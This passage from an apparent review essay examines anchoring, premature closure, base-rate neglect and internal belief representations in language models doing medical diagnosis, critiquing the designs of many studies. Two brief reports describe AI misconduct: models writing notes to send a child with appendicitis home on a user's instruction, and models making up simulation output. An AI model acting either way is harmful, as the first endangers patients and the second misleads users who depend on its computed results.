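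Overconfidence could also explain the rise in surprisal. All four models started with average surprisal between 2.22 and 8.45, which is worse than the 1.61 they would have scored by spreading their probability evenly over the five levels. A score of 8.45 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 4,700 for the correct level, so that model was often almost certain of a wrong one. If a model kept the same answers throughout and simply became surer of them as the text got longer, surprisal would rise in every case it had wrong, even if it never misread a finding. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need the probabilities of all five levels after each exchange. Surprisal also didn't rise in every test, falling from 4.64 to 4.04 for the smaller Gemma model on the conversations that clinicians wrote.

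The mix of patients may have lowered the scores too. Srirag and colleagues used roughly equal numbers of patients at each level, but real departments see far more patients in the middle of the scale than at the top. Suppose a patient is at either level 1 or level 3 and has a complaint that is four times as likely at level 1. With equal numbers of each, the probability of level 1 is 80%. In a department with fifty level 3 patients for every level 1 patient, it is about 7%. A model that had learned the real mix would choose level 3, which would usually be correct in the department but not in the test. The models did choose mostly levels 2 and 3, and the prompt didn't indicate that the mix was unusual.

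This can't be the whole explanation. The clinicians presumably knew the real mix too, and still scored about 0.9. The models scored 0.59 to 0.70 on the finished records of the same balanced set of patients. A prior should also matter less as evidence accumulates, but the models' answers were still concentrated in the middle after the last turn. And every model placed many level 1 patients too low, which is dangerous however rare those patients are.

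The triage results show that models use later evidence badly, but they don't show that models anchor on early evidence. Srirag and colleagues do not look inside the models to explain the failure, but suggest using linear probes and activation patching to do so.

### Order effects in diagnosis

Two tests of diagnosis come closer to measuring anchoring because they vary what comes first. *CLIMB* (2026) simulates patients who have two equally severe conditions. GPT-5.6 identified the condition whose findings opened the consultation about twice as often as the other, despite instructions not to stop at one diagnosis. The model may have anchored on the opening findings, or it may have stopped looking once it found a satisfactory diagnosis, which is closer to premature closure.

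*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) can separate the two errors a little better. The researchers turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of about 26 findings each. After every finding, a model could wait or choose one of ten diagnoses, and choosing ended the case. For each case, the researchers marked when the findings were first sufficient to rule out all but one of the diagnoses.

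They then shuffled the findings that came before that point. This changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. A changed outcome could mean a different diagnosis or no diagnosis at all. But when a model reached the point of sufficient evidence in both orders, it gave the ten diagnoses nearly the same probabilities each time, whereas anchoring should have made them differ.

The comparison excludes every case where the model had already answered, and an early finding may have had the most influence in those cases. Still, it suggests that order mattered here mainly by affecting whether and when the model answered.

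### Answering too soon

In the same experiment, early answers were common and harmful. Seven of the models had an optional reasoning mode. They answered before the evidence was sufficient in 25% to 99% of cases with reasoning off, and in at least 94% with it on. Most were also much less accurate with it on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy, for example, fell from 70.5% to 28.5%.

Feng and colleagues also made the models wait until the evidence was sufficient. Waiting raised accuracy by 30 to 48 points in cases where a model had originally answered too early. This is stronger evidence than a review of past errors because it compares the same cases with and without the early answer. However, the result depends on three other language models' judgments of when the evidence became sufficient. The researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed, but the models may make the same mistakes.

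Some findings trigger early answers more than others. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026), models answered immediately 75.0% of the time when laboratory results came early, compared with 13.9% when the same results came later.

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, define "premature closure" more broadly, as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty". This covers any case in which a model answers when it should have asked a question, declined or sent the patient for urgent care. The researchers tested five models on two sets of medical exam questions. They removed the correct option from half of the questions and told the models to abstain if no option was appropriate. On the questions with no correct option, the models picked a wrong option 55% to 81% of the time in one set and 53% to 82% in the other.

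A prompt that encouraged caution cut the average rate from about 70% to 48%. Four of the models lost only about one point of accuracy on the questions that still had a correct answer. The fifth, Grok 3, improved the most but also became noticeably worse at those questions.

The experiment measures how reluctant models are to reject all the options. That reluctance is a serious fault in a medical adviser, but it isn't premature closure in the sense of settling before the evidence is in. The case still contained everything needed for a diagnosis, and only the matching option was missing. A model could work out the right disease, fail to find it on the list and choose the nearest alternative.

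Handler and colleagues also used written questions from patients and clinicians, some of which left out information that a doctor would need. The models answered without seeking the missing information 73% to 96% of the time when such a question contained no obvious sign of danger, and 5% to 36% of the time when it suggested an emergency. These results are closer to premature closure, but the scoring still counts behaviour that doctors wouldn't call premature closure. In one example, a patient reported hand tremors with little other detail, and Grok 3 replied with a detailed differential diagnosis and some interim advice. It may have answered too readily, but it didn't settle on a single disease.

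In their hardest questions, the researchers tried to push the models into giving unsafe advice. One question described a five-year-old with the classic signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Some models correctly named appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis but made the error of following the instruction and writing the notes.

### Stopping the search, and thin differentials

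A doctor can also close a case too early by not ordering the test that would have changed the diagnosis. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models for this error on 20 complicated blood-cancer cases. Each model had to request information one item at a time over three rounds, from the first appointment to the choice of long-term treatment. After each round, it gave a diagnosis, a differential and a treatment plan.

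Models that obtained more of the available information scored higher overall (a correlation of 0.69). This doesn't prove that asking for more would have helped, since a more capable model might both ask better questions and make better use of the answers. The models obtained about 57% of the information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, often leaving genetic results unread. This is the part of the experiment that best fits premature closure.

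Braitsch and colleagues also report anchoring, because 66% of diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete in the first round were still wrong or incomplete in the third. But the answer key had changed by then. A model could get full marks in the first round for naming a type of leukaemia, but in the third it also had to give the genetic subtype and the risk category. Half of the diagnoses that were correct in the first round were no longer correct in the third, and most of the models that lost marks had kept the right disease but failed to add the detail. Some of the diagnoses that stayed wrong or incomplete may have been marked down for the same reason, so the 66% can't be read as a rate of anchoring.

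The models also varied widely in how often they corrected early errors. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. When the researchers looked for biases in the models' written reasoning, they found an error of any kind in only 8.8% of the evaluations. Anchoring was the most common cognitive bias, but so few errors are weak evidence that it is a dominant cause of failure.

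All 32 models did worst on differential reasoning, averaging 43.6% compared with 66.6% for the diagnosis itself. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 general medical cases and found a similar gap. The models usually got the final diagnosis right but often failed more than 80% of the differential questions. Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", while clinicians preserve uncertainty.

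Their scoring alone doesn't support that conclusion. A model received credit only if it listed every correct condition and no incorrect one. Suppose a question has seven options, and a model independently judges each correctly 80% of the time. It will get all seven right only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the time, so it will fail 79% of such questions even if it never closes early. The scoring treats listing too many conditions the same as listing too few. The researchers had also turned off reasoning modes where they could.

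Brodeur and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They asked o1-preview, an early version of o1, for differentials on 143 difficult published cases. It put the correct diagnosis first in 52% of them and somewhere on its list in 78%. In about a quarter of the cases, the model favoured a wrong diagnosis but still listed the right one. Models can keep alternatives on a list when asked for one, but neither scoring scheme measures whether they assign sensible probabilities to those alternatives.

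### The same facts in a different voice

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, use the term "narrative anchoring" in yet another sense. They had a language model retell each of 1,000 exam cases three times, once as a clinician, once as a patient preoccupied with money and work, and once as a patient who described the illness through family, tradition and metaphor. Another model checked that each retelling kept all the original facts.

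Twelve open models, most of them small, answered 63.5% of the questions correctly in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the second voice and 53.1% in the third. In the clinical version of one case, the patient had no hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease, a form of dementia. In the third voice, the patient denied seeing "phantoms or spirits", and 8 of the 11 models chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes hallucinations.

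This design doesn't separate early evidence from late evidence, so it measures sensitivity to wording rather than anchoring. The retellings also differed in more than voice. The two patient versions were over twice as long as the clinical one, and most contained extra clinical details. Singh and colleagues checked several of these differences, and none explained the gap. But they also generated the patient versions with a more random setting, and they acknowledge that they can't separate its effect from that of the voice. The gap shrank by half when a model first rewrote the patient's account as a clinical note and then answered from the note. Telling the model to ignore the patient's way of speaking removed only 14% of the gap.

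Sensitivity to wording complicates any test that adds an anchor to a case, because the added words may change the answer for reasons unrelated to anchoring. To measure a related effect, Feng and colleagues inserted either a repeated finding or irrelevant text into the same cases. Neither gave the model new information about the patient, yet its next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. A tester therefore needs a third version of each case, with an addition of the same length that favours no diagnosis, and should count as anchoring only the anchor's effect beyond that of the neutral addition.

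## Do language models give base rates the right weight?

Before measuring base-rate neglect in a language model, a tester has to decide which base rate the model should be using. There are three candidates, and for the same disease they can be far apart:

- The stated base rate is the figure in the prompt, such as "2% of patients in this clinic have the disease".
- The real prevalence is how common the disease is among patients like this one. If the prompt doesn't give it, the model has to recall or estimate it.
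- The text frequency is how often the disease comes up in the text the model was trained on. This isn't a base rate in the medical sense, but a model that learns from text may end up using it as one.

Suppose the prompt says that 2% of such patients have the disease, but the model has learned a rate of about 20% from its training text. After a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 9, it answers 69% when the right answer is 16%. The model has neglected the stated base rate and relied fully on the learned one. Telling it to give more weight to how common diseases are could make the answer worse.

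### Estimates before and after a test

Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses Before and After Testing*, gave GPT-4 the questions that Morgan and colleagues had put to US practitioners, and ran each one 100 times. A year later, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an early version of their emergency department study, did the same with o1-preview. Both models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The table gives the median estimates before the test and after a positive result:

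| | Supported by evidence | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42%, then 46–65% | 72%, then 95% | 70%, then 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3%, then 3–9% | 1.4%, then 7.8% | 0.3%, then 2.8% |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 1–4.4%, then 2–11% | 2.5%, then 69% | 5%, then 11% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1%, then 0–8.3% | 26%, then 90% | 15%, then 90% |

For cardiac ischaemia, GPT-4's starting estimate was about right. But its estimates before and after a positive stress test imply a likelihood ratio of about 86, while the evidence supports 2 to 2.7. It either gave the test far too much weight or did not use its starting estimate in the second answer. The estimates from o1-preview imply a ratio of about 2.3. Both implied ratios are rough because the median estimates before and after the test may come from different runs. For pneumonia, both models' starting estimates were far too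 high, as the practitioners' were.

In the infection case, the patient had bacteria in the urine but no symptoms. This is not an infection that needs treating, although the question called it one. Rodman and colleagues think that GPT-4 probably accepted the label without checking it against the symptoms. If so, the error came from following a suggestion and had little to do with how common such infections are.

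A fifth question supplied all the numbers needed to calculate the answer, which was 2%. GPT-4 got it right in almost every run, while the practitioners' median answer was 95%. Versions of this puzzle have been in print since 1978, so GPT-4 may have learned the answer as well as the method. Still, the contrast with pneumonia shows a model can use a stated base rate correctly and be badly wrong about a real prevalence.

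### When the prompt contains every number

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave newer models a harder test of stated base rates, though not a medical one. They invented protein families so that no model could have read about them. Each prompt listed eight protein classes, the prior probability of each, and the exact probability of every experimental result for each class. The model chose experiments one at a time, saw the results and gave updated probabilities for all eight classes.

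The researchers compared those probabilities with the correct ones using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. They tested five open models with reasoning turned off, and all five models' probabilities moved far from the correct ones within a few experiments. After six experiments, an ideal Bayesian reasoner gave the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points higher, on average, than any of the models did. The newer models often picked the most likely class correctly but gave it too much or too little probability, an error that wouldn't show up on a multiple-choice test.

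Turning reasoning on nearly eliminated the problem. The three models that had a reasoning mode came close to the exact answer regardless of how many experiments they were given, and their remaining mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors. A harder version had no formula for the answer and required a simulation. The models correctly identified the need for one, but they couldn't run it, so they made up its output or approximated too crudely. When Filbry and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro write and run Python code, it built a working simulation and again came close to the correct probabilities.

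Applying Bayes' rule to numbers in the prompt is therefore largely a solved problem for current models with reasoning and tools. It remains unclear how such a model would handle a patient whose notes contain no numbers, because the model would have to supply the prior and likelihood ratio before code could multiply them. The experiment also wasn't designed to detect base-rate neglect specifically. A model that ignored the prior could end up as far from the correct answer as one that misread the experiments.

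The choice of numbers also matters, because a tester who uses only moderate base rates can easily mistake neglect for a rounding error. *DIAG* (2026), a method for training models in mathematics, includes an example in which two machines make 60% and 40% of a factory's products, with defect rates of 5% and 3%. Asked how likely it was that a defective item came from the first machine, a model ignored the production shares and answered 5/(5 + 3), or 62.5%, which looks close to the correct answer of 71.4%. In a follow-up question, the first machine makes only 1% of the products. The same shortcut still gives 62.5%, but the correct answer is about 1.7%.

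### Asking for the parts separately

When the prompt gives no numbers, a tester can ask the model for its own prior and likelihoods, calculate the posterior they imply, and compare it with the one the model gives. This checks whether the model's answers are consistent with each other, even if its figures are wrong. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, did this with a question about gender and jobs, in which a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet how likely each person was to be the doctor, told the models that one of the two people had recently performed surgery, and asked again. They also asked what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery.

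Both models' final estimates were close to what Bayes' rule implied, but this is weak evidence about how they weigh base rates. In at least 99% of runs, the models estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. That makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so anyone who performed surgery must be the doctor, whatever the prior. A model that ignored the base rate would have given the same answer. A useful test needs evidence weak enough for the prior to affect the answer.

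The order of the questions also changed the answers. Claude put the probability that the surgeon was the doctor at 100% in all 210 runs where it estimated the shares first, but its median was 95% when it estimated them last. Human subjects showed a smaller effect of the same kind.

Putting each question in a separate conversation would avoid this, but the answers may then be inconsistent with each other. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities of related future events, such as whether a film's rating would pass various thresholds. When they asked about each event in its own conversation, the answers usually broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the 30 scenarios. When they asked about the events in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of the 30. So the prior a model gives in one conversation may differ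 from the one it uses in another. As with doctors' step-by-step ratings, some runs should therefore leave out the intermediate questions.

### Sticking with the usual picture

The opposite error is to rely so much on what is usual that evidence about the individual patient gets too little weight. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar error in medical diagnosis. Its title refers to the Einstellung effect in psychology, where a familiar solution keeps people from seeing a better one.

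They built 5,383 pairs of cases from a large set of synthetic patient records covering 49 diseases. The first case in each pair describes a patient with one disease, A. For the second, a language model replaced the findings that distinguish A from its closest competing diagnosis, B, with findings typical of B and left everything else the same, so the correct diagnosis changes from A to B. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96.1% of them.

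The main measure is the Bias Trap Rate:

Bias Trap Rate = pairs where the model answers A to both cases ÷ pairs where it answers A to the original case

The denominator leaves out pairs where the model got the original wrong, so that simple ignorance of disease A doesn't count as bias. These are the results for five of the models:

| | Original case right | Both cases right | Bias Trap Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
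| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 11.3% | 46.1% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (a medical model) | 45.0% | 7.2% | 66.1% |

Out of 1,000 pairs, GPT-5 would diagnose about 543 of the original cases correctly. In the altered versions of those 543, it would repeat the old diagnosis about 282 times, switch to the new one about 158 times and name some other disease about 103 times.

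The models could often recognise the right answer when they saw it. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 also served as judges when Chen and colleagues built the test, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least two of the three agreed that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis, B. The three models therefore endorsed B in at least two-thirds of the pairs on average. But when they had to make the diagnosis themselves, they switched to B in only 20% to 29% of the pairs whose original case they had got right. Confirming a suggested answer is easier than finding one, but missing knowledge alone can't easily explain the gap.

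Chen and colleagues blame strong priors, and argue that models which fit the general run of medical cases better are more easily misled. Their design makes this hard to show, because they kept only cases where the probabilities recorded for diagnoses A and B were within half a percentage point of each other. A model that stays with A therefore isn't simply favouring the disease that is more common in the data. It may be matching the overall description to a familiar picture of A and giving the changed findings too little weight. GPT-5 ignored the key findings in more than 35% of its errors, which fits that explanation.

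The near-ties may also explain why even the best models got only about half of the original cases right. They also make the Bias Trap Rate harder to interpret, because a model that couldn't use the distinguishing findings and guessed between A and B would score 50%.

The disease a model treats as more common could still be the rarer one in the data. A researcher could check this by sorting the pairs by prevalence. If models stay with A mainly when A is more common, they are relying too much on base rates, but if they stay just as often when A is rarer, the problem is in how they use the evidence.

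### Rare diseases

A model that relies on base rates should do better on common diseases than on rare ones. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a difference. In its system, a language model only talks to the patient and turns the replies into data. A separate program holds a table of priors and likelihoods, applies Bayes' rule, chooses the next question and decides when to stop. The paper uses simulated patients to compare this system with language models that ran the whole consultation themselves.

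They write that the unaided models get sharply worse on rare diseases, and attribute this to the frequency of diseases in medical text. Their main comparison gives little support for either claim. GPT-5.4 on its own ranked the correct disease first in 55% of patients with common diseases, 71% of those with moderately common ones and 54% of those with rare ones, a group of only 13.

A second comparison shows a clearer difference. Kesmen and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 how likely each symptom was in each of 18 diseases, then generated patients from those estimates. They scored each system on a combination of how often it gave a diagnosis and how often that diagnosis was right. GPT-5.4 scored 95 on common diseases and 75 on rare ones, while the Bayesian system, using the same estimates, scored 83 on common diseases and 84 on rare ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a smaller drop, from 88 to 79. A model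 that favours common diseases would show this pattern, but each test had only 50 patients. The researchers did not check whether the drop followed how often the diseases appear in text or how common they are in reality.

A model that uses real prevalence correctly can still do worse on rare diseases, which can look like bias when a test contains more rare cases than a clinic would see, as in the triage experiment. Kesmen and colleagues' own program, which follows Bayes' rule by design, shows how a prior can lower accuracy on rare diseases. With priors taken from how common each disease was in the training records, it ranked the correct disease first for 8 of the 13 patients with rare diseases. With equal priors for every disease, it did so for 10 of the 13, but no longer did so for two patients with moderately common diseases. Overall accuracy was 70% either way, probably because the program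 asks at least 12 questions before it gives a diagnosis, and by then the evidence usually outweighs the prior. Errors in the use of base rates will be easiest to see when there is little other evidence.

### Counting words in the training text

The idea that models use text frequency as a base rate can be examined more directly when the training text is public. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, took 719 multiple-choice exam questions that ask for the most likely diagnosis and answered them by counting words. GPT-4o picked out five findings from each question. The researchers then counted how often each candidate disease appeared in a body of training text, and how often it appeared near each finding. If C(d) is the number of times disease d appears and C(d, x) the number of times it appears near finding x, the score is:

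score(d) = log C(d) + the sum over findings of log [C(d, x) ÷ C(d)]

This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with text frequency in place of prevalence. The first term is the prior, and each term in the sum estimates how likely a finding is in that disease. The disease with the highest score is the answer.

The method uses no medical information beyond these counts, but it got 46.7% of the questions right, compared with 44.1% for OLMo 7B, a small model trained on the same text. With counts from a reconstruction of LLaMA 65B's training text, the method scored 44.5%, while LLaMA 65B itself scored 47.0%. Guessing would have scored 20%.

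The models and the counting method mostly got different questions right. The counting method and OLMo were both correct on 24.8% of the questions, compared with the 20.6% expected from two unrelated methods with the same scores. If OLMo had chosen its answers mainly by these counts, the overlap would have been much larger. Both models are weak by current standards, and the result may not hold for stronger ones.

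The comparison tests the whole formula, not just the prior, so it doesn't show whether a model gives extra probability to diseases that come up often in text. A researcher could test this by finding the weight on log C(d) that best predicts the model's answers, including the wrong ones. The claim that models overrate diseases because they have read about them often is plausible but still largely untested.

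### What a test has to vary

Most of these experiments change either the base rate or the evidence. To tell neglect of the base rate from excessive reliance on it, a tester has to change both. Take the two clinics again, with base rates of 2% and 20%, and a test whose likelihood ratio is 9 if positive and 1/9 if negative. Five judges would give these probabilities:

| Judge | 2% clinic, positive | 20% clinic, positive | 2% clinic, negative | 20% clinic, negative |
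|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs everything correctly | 16% | 69% | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| Ignores the base rate and starts from even odds | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Uses a remembered base rate of 5% | 32% | 32% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Gives the base rate double weight | 0.4% | 36% | under 0.01% | 0.7% |
| Gives the evidence half weight | 6% | 43% | 0.7% | 8% |

(The weights apply on the logarithmic scale, as in the formula for measuring neglect in doctors.)

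Changing the clinic identifies the judges who don't use the stated base rate, because their answers stay the same. Separating the last two judges requires the other comparison, changing the result from negative to positive. That change should multiply the odds by 81. It does so for the judge who gives the base rate double weight, but it multiplies them by only 9 for the judge who gives the evidence half weight.

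A tester needs probabilities to detect this difference. If the judges only had to name the more likely of two diagnoses, the last two would agree on every case, because doubling the weight of the base rate always favors the same diagnosis as halving the weight of the evidence. *MedEinst* and *Counting Clues* score only the diagnosis a model chooses, so neither could distinguish the two errors, even with more cases.

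*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), an experiment on people, tests for base-rate neglect without needing the correct probability, which is sometimes unknown. It compares decisions about a common disease with decisions about a rare one, so subjects don't need to calculate anything or know the true base rates. The comparison can reveal neglect but can't measure how strong it is.

Finally, a tester can change the name of the disease. If the prompt states the base rate and the likelihood ratio, the correct answer is the same whether the disease is real or invented. A model can't remember a base rate for an invented disease, so if it gives the same answer in both clinics, it is neglecting the stated one. If it uses the stated base rate for an invented disease but not for a real one, something it has learned about the real disease is interfering. To find out whether the interference comes from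 the disease's actual prevalence or from how often it appears in text, the tester needs diseases for which the two differ, such as a rare tumour that textbooks often discuss and a common complaint that is rarely written about.

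## Do models hold a weighted set of diagnoses internally?

If a model weighs several diagnoses at once, it should have an internal version of a doctor's differential, with a probability for each condition. Researchers can look for it by asking the model to write its differential, by calculating how likely the model is to write each disease's name, or by training a probe to decode the model's belief from its activations. These methods can give different results for the same patient, and only the probe uses the model's internal activations rather than its output.

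### What the text and the output probabilities leave out

A written differential usually ranks diagnoses without giving their probabilities, so a model may list pulmonary embolism second whether its probability is 40% or 2%. Models seldom write that a diagnosis is uncertain. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, the best model not fine-tuned for the task scored 0.057 out of 1 on recognising uncertainty in hospital records, while fine-tuned models scored 0.59 to 0.66. The low score measures only what the models write, and their activations might still distinguish a clear case from a doubtful one.

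Output probabilities look more direct, because the model computes them before it picks a word. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested these probabilities on the records of 660 hospital patients. They turned each patient's vital signs and laboratory results into a paragraph and asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B whether the patient had sepsis, an arrhythmia or congestive heart failure. Doctors reviewing the charts had found these conditions in 43%, 16% and 11% of the patients.

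The researchers compared the percentage a model wrote with the probability it gave to the answer "Yes". They scored both by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher estimate than a random patient without it. Guessing scores 50%. The average AUC was 50.9% for the written percentages and 49.9% for the answer probabilities.

The answer probabilities barely changed from patient to patient, staying between 0.323 and 0.337. Mistral still looked well calibrated for sepsis. Its calibration error (the typical gap between predicted and actual rates) was 0.07, slightly better than the 0.09 of a conventional classifier trained on the raw data. But the error was low only because 43% of the patients had sepsis, which isn't far from the roughly one-third probability Mistral gave every patient. For heart failure, which 11% of the patients had,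 the error was 0.21.

Gao and colleagues also trained a classifier on the activations of each model's last layer. It did much better, and for sepsis it nearly matched the conventional classifier. But the conventional classifier did at least as well using only the raw measurements, so the activations may have supplied little more than a copy of those measurements, from which the new classifier learned to predict the diagnosis. The result therefore doesn't establish that the models had worked out more than their answers revealed.

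Another approach is to score the name of each disease. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model-Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, used perplexity, which measures how surprising a piece of text is to a model. For a name of N tokens, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens)

A lower score means the name is more predictable after the case description. The researchers scored lists of ten diagnoses that GPT-4, Bard and Llama 2 had written for 392 published cases. The median score was 43.3 for correct diagnoses and 133.3 for wrong ones, and the AUC was 0.666. Within a list, the correct diagnosis scored lower than the average wrong one about 90% of the time. It had the lowest score in the list only about a quarter of the time, compared with about a tenth for picking at random.

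All the scores came from a separate small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, so they don't show what the models that wrote the lists would have computed. A larger model might separate the diagnoses better, but its scores would still depend on the length and style of each disease's name. In one list, the correct diagnosis, "immune checkpoint inhibitor-associated pneumonitis", had a perplexity of 19.0, and the wrong diagnosis, "infection", had 30.7. Suppose that "infection" is one token and the longer name is eight. The probability of the whole name is then 1/30.7, or about 3%, for "infection", and (1/19)⁸, or about 1 in 17 billion, for the pneumonitis. The pneumonitis therefore ranks higher on the average per token but lower on the total, and neither measure is the probability that the patient has the disease.

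*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found output probabilities promising for predicting whether a model's answer to a medical question is correct. That only requires the probability to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, whereas a differential needs a sensible probability for each disease, including those the model didn't choose.

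A single probability can be ambiguous even when it is accurate. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a middling probability may mean that the symptoms fit two diseases equally well, in which case the patient needs more tests. It may also mean that the case is unlike any the model handles reliably, in which case someone other than the model should decide.

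### A diagnosis that the prompt never mentions

The best-known study of a model's internals during diagnosis is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short case about a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model to choose one other symptom to inquire about.

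The model's most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The researchers traced the answer with an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly the active features contribute to each other and to the next word. It showed these steps:

1. Features for pregnancy, abdominal pain, headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests became active.
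2. Together they activated features for preeclampsia. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure, and the other findings contributed less.
3. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts also became active, as a secondary possibility.
4. The preeclampsia features activated features for other symptoms of preeclampsia, which led to the two likely answers.

Some of these features were the ones that respond most strongly to the word "preeclampsia" in other texts, although the word did not appear in the prompt. The researchers suppressed these features to test whether they affected the answer. The features for the related symptoms switched off, and the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

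This is good evidence that the preeclampsia features helped cause the answer and that the model had an alternative available, but it doesn't show how much weight the alternative had. Suppose a model gives preeclampsia 95%, gallbladder disease 4% and everything else 1%. Without preeclampsia, gallbladder disease has 4/5 of the remaining weight, or 80%. If the weights are instead 60%, 35% and 5%, it has 35/40, or about 88%. Gallbladder disease becomes the top diagnosis in both cases, so the experiment would give the same result whether the model gave preeclampsia 95% or 60%.

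A researcher also can't infer the weight of each diagnosis from how strongly its features respond. Features have no common scale, so a diagnosis whose feature has an activation of 8 isn't necessarily twice as probable as one whose feature has an activation of 4. One disease may also have many more features than another, depending on how the researchers trained the dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues grouped related features by hand to make the graph readable.

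A disease's features may also be active only because the findings often appear near its name in text. In another example, about a woman with a sudden severe headache, features for meningitis symptoms were active although the researchers did not consider meningitis particularly likely. To treat activations as weights, a researcher would have to show that they change by the right amount when the evidence or the base rate changes. For instance, raising the base rate from 2% to 20% should multiply the disease's odds by 12.25.

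In a harder case, a 45-year-old man had a month of worsening tiredness and breathlessness, and his ankles swelled by evening. The model suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure were active and received input from the features for breathlessness and swollen ankles. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, were also active, but received only weak input from the features for his symptoms.

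Asking about chest pain helps to separate the two conditions, but Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was in each, or whether the danger of acute coronary syndrome had influenced its choice. A sensible doctor may ask about an unlikely condition because missing it could kill the patient, so questions reflect the stakes as well as the probabilities. A researcher who inferred weights from the model's questions would therefore overestimate the probability the model assigns to dangerous diseases.

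Lindsey and colleagues present the preeclampsia case, which has textbook symptoms and one clear candidate diagnosis, as a proof of concept. They say that the graph shows only part of the computation, and that the model seems to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some less medically sound than others.

### Beliefs that the next word doesn't reveal

There is clearer evidence of internal probabilities in much simpler models. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from artificial sources. (The residual stream is the vector that passes from layer to layer.) Each source moved between hidden states and produced a token at every step. Someone who sees only the tokens can't be certain of the current state but can give each state a probability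 and update it after every token:

new probability of state j ∝ the sum over states i of [old probability of i × chance of moving from i to j and producing the observed token]

Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. This update is Bayes' rule for a hidden state that can change over time. In diagnosis, the disease would be the hidden state and the findings the tokens.

The first source had three states and three tokens. The researchers used linear regression to predict the three correct probabilities from the 64 numbers in the model's final layer. Plotted in a triangle, the correct probabilities form a fractal, and the predicted ones reproduced it. The pattern also appeared when the researchers fitted the regression to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. It vanished when they shuffled the probabilities among the sequences, so the regression had not created it.

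The model had only learned to predict the next token, but its activations contained more than that prediction. The paper gives the example of a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit (0 or 1). Before seeing any digits, an observer doesn't know where in the cycle the source is, and the next digit has a 50% chance of being 1. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the random digit comes next, but the chance of a 1 is still 50%, so the prediction doesn't reflect what the observer has learned about the source's position.

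Shai and colleagues tested this with a data source that leads to 36 different beliefs, many of which imply the same next-token prediction. The distances between the model's decoded beliefs closely followed the distances between the correct ones (R² = 0.95) and only loosely followed the differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The researchers had to combine activations from all the layers to recover these beliefs, because the last layer's activations no longer distinguished all of them. Output probabilities and the activations in Gao and colleagues' experiment both come from the end of the network, so they could miss distinctions present in earlier layers.

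These transformers were trained on a single source, and the best way to predict its output was to track its hidden state. A general language model learns from many kinds of text, and it may not need accurate probabilities for a patient's possible diseases to write plausible medical text.

### Testing a model's beliefs against the correct ones

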